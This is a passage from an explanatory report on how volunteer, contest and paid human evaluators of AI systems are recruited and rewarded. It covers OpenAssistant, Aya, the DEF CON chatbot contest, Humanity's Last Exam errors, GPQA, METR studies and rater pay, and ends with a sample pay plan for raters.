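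The site remains relevant despite this. It had collected more than 3 million votes by the time Singh and colleagues wrote about it, and Chen and colleagues still described its ranking as widely cited in November 2026.

### Volunteers who built training data

OpenAssistant and Aya asked volunteers to do more than vote. LAION, a German non-profit, started OpenAssistant in 2022, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Companies usually keep the human feedback used to train their chatbots private, and the project was meant to give everyone a free alternative. Volunteers wrote both the questions and the assistant's replies, then rated each other's messages. So they were mostly judging other people's writing rather than AI output, although developers use both kinds of ratings to train AI in much the same way.

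In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings in 35 languages. That averages nearly three ratings per message and about 34 per volunteer, but some people did far more than others. The project awarded points and ranked contributors on a leaderboard, which may have encouraged the most active people to do even more. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the data may overrepresent those people's values and interests. In a survey of contributors, 89% were men and the median age was 26. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers were also mostly men, but they were older.

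The ratings were also the project's main check on quality, so a mistake that most volunteers shared could go unnoticed. Models trained on the data did better on standard tests than the same models without that training. The data was therefore useful, but the test results don't show whether the volunteers were more careful than paid workers would have been.

Aya, a project led by the research lab of the AI company Cohere, looked for people fluent in languages that most datasets cover poorly. Over a year, 2,997 people from 110 countries took part, and native speakers wrote or edited 204,000 pairs of requests and answers in 65 languages, according to *Aya Model* (2024). The project also used a leaderboard to keep people contributing.

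That averages about 3,100 pairs per language, but the contributions were very uneven. In a language with only a few active volunteers, one person's habits can shape much of what a model learns. *Aya Dataset* (2024) reports that the project later checked samples of the work. Such checks can find bad grammar or a wrong fact in an answer, but they are less likely to reveal that half of a language's answers came from someone who always writes three short sentences, because each answer looks fine by itself.

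Volunteers allowed Aya to cover so many languages. A company that paid raters might have struggled to find enough qualified people in some of them. Aya's most important advantage may therefore have been who took part, as it was in the projects where volunteers had a connection to the subject.

### Players who tried to break chatbots

At the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, more than 2,000 people tried to make chatbots from eight companies misbehave. Each person had 50 minutes at a laptop and chose from a list of challenges, such as getting a chatbot to make a false claim. They earned points when judges accepted a result, and the highest scorers won expensive graphics cards.

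The scoring rewarded players for completing as many challenges as they could before time ran out. They gained nothing by finding a second, more serious way to complete a challenge once they had scored it, or by pursuing a worrying fault that wasn't on the list. The contest could therefore produce many examples of known kinds of failure, but it was a poor way to discover new kinds or to learn how common each kind was.

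According to the organisers' figures, players succeeded in roughly 15% of about 17,000 conversations. That total includes conversations that players gave up on without submitting anything, so 15% is not the share of submitted reports that were valid. Players were also all trying to cause failures, so the figure doesn't show how often failures occur in ordinary use.

Judges had to decide whether each submission counted, which was hard when a chatbot's answer was only partly wrong. With a time limit and a visible leaderboard, players had little to lose by submitting doubtful cases. The organisers could have discouraged this by deducting points for rejected submissions, like the penalty for errors described earlier. But some players would then have left real problems unreported because they weren't sure the judges would agree.

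### Prizes for questions that AI got wrong

By 2024, the best models were scoring above 90% on tests that had recently been difficult for them. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI responded by asking experts for much harder questions, which became Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with at least one accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Scale Labs' paper reports that nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees.

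In *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), people reviewed a question only after several leading AI models had failed to answer it correctly. Of more than 70,000 submissions, 13,000 passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored them, and the organisers and further experts chose the final questions. Reviewers did not have to verify a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

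Testing the questions on AI first removed easy ones with little effort, but it also favoured questions with wrong official answers, because a model that solves such a question correctly appears to fail. Suppose 5% of all submissions have a wrong official answer, and the AI models "fail" 98% of those but only 15% of the sound ones. Questions pass the test when the models fail them, so about 19% of submissions pass, almost the same as in the real contest. This comprises 4.9% of submissions that are faulty and 14.3% that are sound. About a quarter of the questions that reach a reviewer are therefore faulty, five times the original share.

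This can happen without anyone cheating. A professor who makes a mistake in a calculation sees that every model's answer differs from their own and may take this as proof that the question is hard. The prize also gives the professor a reason not to recheck the calculation. An expert reviewer might catch the mistake, but probably not in five minutes if the problem took the professor a week.

### What the audits found

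The organisers knew that some errors had got through, so in early 2025 they offered rewards to people who found them. According to the terms that Scale AI published, they paid only the first person to report each major error. They didn't guarantee a reward for any report, and they alone decided which ones counted. Someone could therefore spend two days checking a physics problem and get nothing because another person had reported the error first, or because the organisers considered it minor. Under such rules, people do best by looking for errors they can find quickly.

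The programme ended in March 2025. The organisers removed every error that people had correctly reported, along with questions easily answered with a web search, and settled on a final set of 2,500.

Many errors remained. Later in 2025, Andrew White and colleagues at the research lab FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers in chemistry and biology. In checks by Phan and colleagues, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Experts who disagree may also be mistaken, so these disagreement rates are not exactly the share of wrong answers.

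Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions. Outside experts checked each question, its answer and the written explanation, while AI models tried to solve it independently. The researchers then sorted the questions into three groups:

- **Correct as published:** 668 questions.
- **Corrected:** 1,143 questions, which two teams of experts repaired separately before a final review.
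- **Uncertain:** 689 questions that the researchers couldn't settle, often because the experts disagreed or the question depended on an unstated assumption.

This doesn't mean that almost three-quarters of the answers were wrong, since many of the corrected questions had a fault only in the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. About half of the answers to questions that failed the first check were still fully valid, though in mathematics and biology more than a third were definitely wrong.

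The corrections made a large difference to the scores:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, after corrections | Corrected questions only, original | Corrected questions only, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

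The last two columns cover only questions whose text or answer changed. On these questions, the models had often been right when the answer key was wrong, and GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Across the whole exam, the order of the four models stayed the same, so the uncorrected version ranked them fairly well, but it understated how close each one was to expert knowledge.

The gains may be overstated, because the researchers used AI models to find suspicious answers and suggest repairs. If the experts sometimes accepted a model's confident but wrong suggestion, the new answer key would contain some of the models' own mistakes, and models would score higher for repeating them. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba and included its models in the test, but those models didn't gain unusually much.

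Errors in the exam's official answers matter more as models improve. Suppose 15% of the official answers are wrong and no model ever matches one of those. When the exam came out, models got less than 10% of the questions right, so the wrong official answers would have caused at most about one failure in six. In late 2026, the best score on the Scale Labs leaderboard was 54.8%, and at that level they would cause a third of the model's failures.

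The organisers have therefore kept correcting the exam. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, an edition that it updates based on reports from outside experts and its own checks. It also replaced some easy questions with harder ones that it had kept private.

The prizes seem to have attracted people who could write very hard questions, and no unpaid project of this kind has a comparable record. But the checking was weak. The organisers offered up to $5,000 for a question that AI models failed, and reviewers could pass it without confirming that the answer was right. Slower review with the same prizes might have avoided most of these errors.

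### A bonus that needed experts to agree

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues used a different rule for GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They hired people who had a doctorate or were studying for one to write the questions. Writers earned bonuses when other experts in their field answered correctly, and when skilled people from other fields answered incorrectly despite having web access.

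A writer whose official answer was wrong would usually lose the part of the bonus that depended on experts. In the earlier example, about 26% of the questions were faulty. Suppose an independent expert agrees with a sound official answer 70% of the time and with a wrong one 10% of the time. If the organisers keep only the questions on which the expert agrees, the share of faulty ones falls to about 5%.

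GPQA's experts chose the official answer only 65% of the time, or 74% after excluding clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. People from other fields reached 34%, despite spending more than half an hour on each question on average. The gap suggests that the questions tested real expertise. But when an expert and the question's writer disagree, someone still has to find out which of them is right.

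The rule also costs more, because several people have to spend a long time on each question. Like other payments for agreement, it discourages people from using knowledge that few others share. This would have been a problem for HLE, which was meant to contain questions so specialised that very few people could answer them.

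## How should evaluators of AI be recruited and paid?

Some of the largest gaps in accuracy between groups of evaluators came from who took part. An employer can influence who takes part through the job it advertises. Economists have tested this in recruitment drives for public jobs by randomly varying the advertisement and looking at who applied.

### Who answers the advertisement

In 2011 the Mexican government recruited 350 community development agents to work in poor and often violent areas. In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012) compared 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites that advertised about $500 a month with 41 that advertised about $375. All applicants sat a three-hour exam covering intelligence, personality and interest in public service.

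Higher pay for public-sector jobs attracted applicants who had earned 22% more in their last job and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. These applicants also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on public-service motivation, so there was no sign that better pay put off public-spirited people. The evidence is weaker for motivation than for ability, because people taking an exam for a public job can make themselves sound public-spirited but can't fake a high IQ score. The study also didn't test how well anyone did the job.

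*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found the opposite in Uganda. BRAC, a large development organisation, was recruiting women as part-time health promoters, who visit households to give advice and sell goods such as soap and painkillers. Promoters' earnings varied widely, and different recruitment leaflets listed monthly earnings of up to about $59, up to $9 or at least $2.

The $59 leaflet attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the $2 leaflet. But J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that women who had volunteered in health care before were less likely to apply when they saw the higher figure. Promoters who had answered the $59 leaflet were 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years than those who had answered the $2 leaflet, and they carried out fewer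 checks on pregnant women and new mothers.

In a separate test, women who read the high figure were more likely to think the job put making money ahead of improving health. This resembles Bénabou and Tirole's idea that pay carries information about a task, except that here the figure changed what people thought the job was for. Some promoters may also have quit out of disappointment, since many must have earned far less than $59.

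Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) varied the recruitment posters for a new government health job in rural Zambia (*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*). Posters in some districts advertised the job as a way to "boost your career", while those in others read "Want to serve your community?" Neither mentioned a wage. The people hired through both posters received the same information about careers and trained together for a year, so any later difference in their work should come from who had applied.

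On average, the career poster attracted applicants who were more talented but cared less about helping others. But its most talented applicants cared as much as the most talented ones the community poster attracted. Ashraf and colleagues had predicted this, because talented people have better alternatives and are unlikely to apply for a village health job unless they care about it. The hiring panels chose mainly on talent, so they avoided the less public-spirited applicants. People hired through the career poster made 29% more household visits, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower where they worked.

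The Mexican and Ugandan results probably differ because of what applicants already knew. Applicants in Mexico knew the post was a salaried government job, while the women in Uganda knew little about a role that was partly charity and partly sales, so they inferred more about it from the advertised earnings. A lawyer who sees an advert offering $400 an hour for rating legal answers already regards it as paid work. A volunteer project that starts advertising money is more like the Ugandan case, and could lose some of its most committed people.

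The Zambian result also suggests that a generous offer works best when the employer is good at choosing among applicants. Suppose that $40 an hour attracts 50 applicants, of whom 10 are strong raters, and $80 an hour attracts 200, of whom 30 are strong. An employer who hires 20 people at random will get about four strong raters at $40 and three at $80. An employer with a reliable test of rating ability will get 10 at $40 and 20 at $80.

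### Paying people to set a human baseline

A *human baseline* is the score that people get on a test given to an AI model. If the people don't try, the model looks better by comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of what models know about chemistry and biology, warns that a poor baseline could make a model seem more dangerous than it is. It says that incentives can substantially affect people's scores, and asks developers to report how long participants had and what resources they could use.

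METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has paid professionals to complete software tasks so that it can compare them with AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that participants earned one bonus for succeeding and another for finishing faster than other people. Reviewers could watch recordings of participants' screens to catch cheating, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. The speed bonus makes some sense because the study measured how long tasks take, but it means the times come from people who were hurrying. If raters were paid the same bonus for checking answers, it would reward them for skimming.

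A developer can also test whether a bonus matters before relying on it. *ChatBench* (2025), which compares how people do on test questions with and without a chatbot's help, ran one pilot without a bonus for correct answers and another with one. Average accuracy on mathematics questions was higher with the bonus in 19 of 27 comparisons. If the bonus had no effect and the comparisons were independent, 19 or more would favor the bonus about 3% of the time, but many of the comparisons overlapped, so the evidence is weaker than that. The researchers had worried that a bonus would tempt people to look up the answers, but they saw no evidence of this and kept the bonus.

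Pay practices vary. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviews 88 papers on how people make decisions with AI help, and five of them mention a bonus but no base pay. In one of these, only the two annotators who made the most virtual money received large bonuses. This arrangement tempts people to take wild risks, as a leaderboard can. According to the NeurIPS conference checklist reproduced in *Focal Reward* (2026), the ethics code of this leading AI conference requires that data workers receive at least the minimum wage in the country of whoever collects the data.

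Some researchers test raters before hiring them. In *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models* (2025), graduate students and recent graduates scored a practice conversation and could continue only if their scores were close to the standard answers. This is sensible when raters look for factual errors, but when they judge style, it may remove careful people whose taste differs from the researchers'.

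### When the terms drive people away

METR has also seen how working conditions can distort a study. In early 2025 it paid experienced open-source programmers $150 an hour and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. That August, METR began a second study with newer AI tools and cut the rate to $50 an hour.

METR (2026) considers the second set of results unreliable, mainly because more programmers refused to take part when they learned they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% among 10 programmers who returned from the first study and by 4% among 47 new ones, but neither result was statistically significant.

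A study will underestimate how much time AI saves if programmers withhold some of the tasks it speeds up. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time needed for five of them but doesn't affect the rest. AI then saves 25% of the total time. If the programmer withholds two of the tasks that AI speeds up, the study will find a saving of about 19%.

METR thinks that programmers' growing expectations of AI and the lower pay both hurt recruitment, and that the expectations mattered more. It can't separate their effects, because both changed at the same time and it didn't assign pay at random. METR is now considering shorter experiments and higher pay. A company that forbids raters to use AI could similarly put off people who are skilled at using it to find sources.

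### The market for expert raters

In October 2026, recruiters advertised $170 an hour for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS. Rates differ greatly between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares advertisements open to US residents on 4 December 2026. In law, medicine and finance, Surge AI advertised $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. In the typical category, the highest-paying platform offered more than four times as much as the lowest-paying. The categories are broad, so some of the gap must come from differences in the skills required.

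Workers also learn little from an advertised rate about how long the work will last. In late 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta called Musen, which had employed about 5,000 data labellers at its peak. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that Mercor offered them work on a very similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. Mercor promised steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours, but a worker would need 31% more hours to earn as much as before. One contractor said the tasks were nearly identical, according to VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. Mercor's head of communications called the workers' claims "inaccurate".

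No one has published figures on whether Nova's labels were worse than Musen's. Yin and colleagues found that people did worse after their bonuses were cut, which gives some reason to expect that Nova's labels were worse.

One lawsuit alleges that Scale AI pays workers for only a set amount of time on each task, even if the task takes longer, according to Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site. If that is true, a worker who finds a difficult error just before the limit has to check it for free or let it go. Workers have also sued Mercor for collecting and exposing their personal data, as Bindley (2026) reports in *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*.

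Mercor generally advises AI companies to pay raters by the hour, at least at first. Mercor's *Incentive Structures* argues that raters paid per task rush and skip hard tasks in favour of easy ones. Skipping hard tasks could leave a company with few judgments of the answers it most needs checked. Mercor also warns that limiting paid time per task discourages raters from taking complex tasks.

Mercor has a financial interest in this advice because it takes a fixed percentage of what raters earn, so it makes more money when they work longer or charge more. It acknowledges that vendors may recommend overqualified people. Its advice on hourly pay is nevertheless consistent with the Planet Hunters experiment, in which paid workers were most accurate when they earned by the minute.

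### Should the work rest on interest instead of pay?

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, argue that better pay rules won't solve the problem. In their account, payment gradually replaces people's interest in the work. Contributors then look for shortcuts, and platforms respond with more money and tighter control, which further weakens contributors' interest. Splitting the work into tiny, repetitive tasks also weakens their interest because it hides the work's purpose. They point to Wikipedia and Reddit, where unpaid people produce valuable material because they enjoy it or belong to a community.

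One proposal is for developers to use pay sparingly and build settings where people produce useful data by doing something they already want to do. Games are the main example, because the designer can control the rules while players still choose to play.

The comparison with Wikipedia doesn't isolate the effect of pay, since its editors choose their own subjects and differ in many other ways from people who label images on Mechanical Turk. The experiments on crowding out barely support the first step of the argument, since most of the harm they found appeared after the reward ended. The proposal also suits some kinds of data better than others. A game can record natural conversation because people enjoy chatting and arguing, but hardly anyone checks long lists of citations for fun.

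The objection that unpaid evaluation is unfair is at least as serious. Someone with two jobs has less time to volunteer than someone with a comfortable income, so unpaid projects tend to leave out poorer people's judgments. If a company then sells the resulting model, the volunteers have in effect worked unpaid for its shareholders. Santy and colleagues accept that games will attract some groups more than others and that contributors deserve fair compensation. They also describe how users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, altered or deleted their posts to protest against companies profiting from them.

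One suggested remedy is to reward contributors afterwards, without telling them in advance. This fits the nursery-school experiment, where a surprise certificate did not reduce children's interest in drawing. But a project can surprise people only once, because when contributors hear that the last group received $500, they will expect it too. Someone who has to pay rent also can't rely on a payment that nobody has promised.

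Paid and unpaid contributors may also want more similar things than this debate suggests. *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions* (Wallace, Massachi and colleagues, 2025) studied both groups on Drafty, a public spreadsheet about computer science professors that anyone can edit. In it, 121 people chose between pairs of imaginary tasks that differed in pay, length, difficulty and other features.

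Paid workers cared most about hourly pay, and unpaid visitors cared most about whether a task seemed interesting, ethical or helpful to others. But both groups preferred more money to less and liked interesting work. For paid workers, making a boring $16-an-hour task interesting was worth about $3.23 an hour. Neither group liked earning points or badges, or having to give personal information. Visitors who had made only accurate edits were almost twice as attracted by a possible payment for exceptional work as other visitors. The choices were hypothetical. Everyone who finished the survey also had a one-in-four chance of a $25 gift card, so the visitors who answered may have been unusually interested in money.

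The visitors' real edits were 96% accurate, compared with 76% for paid workers, but the two groups had different tasks. Wallace and colleagues asked each paid worker to add a missing professor, which meant finding six facts, while visitors could correct whatever they happened to know. The gap was widest for the year a professor had joined the university, which visitors got right 94% of the time and paid workers 50%.

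Workers paid $8, $12 and $16 an hour were 79%, 76% and 73% accurate, and the differences were not significant. This suggests that a few extra dollars won't attract experts by themselves. In the survey, the workers paid $16 reported knowing slightly less about computer science than those paid $8. Workers chose which offer to accept, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from higher pay.

### A plan for 20 raters

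Suppose a company wants 20 raters to check long AI-written answers to engineering questions and list every error. Checking each answer takes about an hour, and the raters will work 20 hours a week for eight weeks.

The table gives a possible plan and the support for each choice. "Experiment" means a randomized experiment tested a similar choice on people doing checking or labelling work. "Analogy" means the evidence comes from a different kind of work or from simulations. "Judgment" means the choice rests on reasoning alone.

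| Decision | Plan | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Advertise a good rate and hire on a paid sample of the work | Analogy: public jobs in Mexico and Zambia |
| Pilot | Check whether extra effort finds more errors before fixing the bonus | Experiment: bonuses helped proofreaders but not transcribers |
| Unit of pay | Pay by the hour, with no time limit per answer | Experiment: workers looking for planets |
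| Paid training | Pay for training at the same rate | Judgment |
| Having a bonus | Reward measured quality | Experiment: proofreaders |
| Size of the bonus | Up to $20 an hour on top of $80 | Judgment |
| Gold questions | Plant known errors in 15% of the answers | Analogy: simulations with survey and protein data |
| AI tools | Let raters use them to find sources, and ask them to say so | Judgment |
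| Changes in pay | Give everyone all the rates and dates before they start | Analogy: people rating cookies |
| Comparison | Have every rater work under two pay schemes, in random order | Judgment |

In the pilot, each rater checks a few answers whose errors the company already knows and hands in a report. The company waits until it has the report before asking the rater to spend another half hour on the same answers. If the total share of known errors found rises from 65% to 80%, more effort helps and a bonus is worth trying. If it rises only to 66%, the company should spend the money on people who know more engineering.

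A rater's bonus depends on their score, which is the percentage of known errors they find minus the percentage of their reports that are clearly false. Each point above 40 adds $0.50 an hour, up to $20. For example, a rater who finds 65% of the errors, and whose reports are clearly false 5% of the time, scores 60 and earns an extra $10 an hour.

The deduction exists because the planet hunters paid for each mark drew more boxes without finding more planets. Raters should be able to label a report as doubtful without losing points, and to dispute a deduction. Otherwise they have a reason to leave out real errors they aren't sure about.

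Any choice of bonus size is a guess. A bonus worth a tenth of base pay had little effect on proofreaders' work, and people who checked AI-written sentences for Google DeepMind didn't clearly do better when they had a chance to double their pay.

Engineers make the gold questions by taking answers they have already corrected and putting some of the AI's original mistakes back in. They should include persuasive mistakes as well as obvious ones. Each rater gets 12 of these planted answers every four weeks, with four known errors in each, for a total of 48. Luck would still typically move a rater's bonus for the four weeks by about $275, which is a reason to keep the bonus small compared with the $6,400 in base pay.

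Each rater earns a flat $90 an hour for four weeks and $80 an hour plus the bonus for the other four. A coin toss decides which half of the raters starts with the bonus. If the bonus averages $10 an hour, the two schemes cost the same, so the company learns which is the better way to spend the money. The trial costs about $288,000 in wages, of which about $43,000 pays for checking planted answers.

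Having every rater try both schemes makes smaller differences detectable, because raters vary so much in ability. Suppose their true ability to find errors has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If ten raters stayed on each scheme for all eight weeks, the difference between schemes would have to be at least 14 points for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing each rater's results under the two schemes reduces that to about six points, provided the bonus helps everyone by a similar amount. The performance bonus in the proofreading experiment raised recall by 6.5 points, so 20 raters would be barely enough to detect an effect of that size.

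This design's weakness is that one scheme may affect how people behave under the next. A rater who loses the bonus after four weeks may put in less effort, as the festival workers did, which would make the bonus look better than it is. The higher flat rate and the advance notice should reduce this risk. The company can also check whether raters who had the bonus first do worse on the flat rate, although with ten people in each order it would detect only a large difference.

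It should also audit some work that the bonus doesn't reward, such as how clearly raters explain the errors they find, in case the bonus leads raters to neglect it.

The company hires everyone before the trial begins, so it can't learn from the results which scheme would attract better raters. To find out, it would have to advertise the two schemes in different places chosen at random, as the Mexican government did with different wages.
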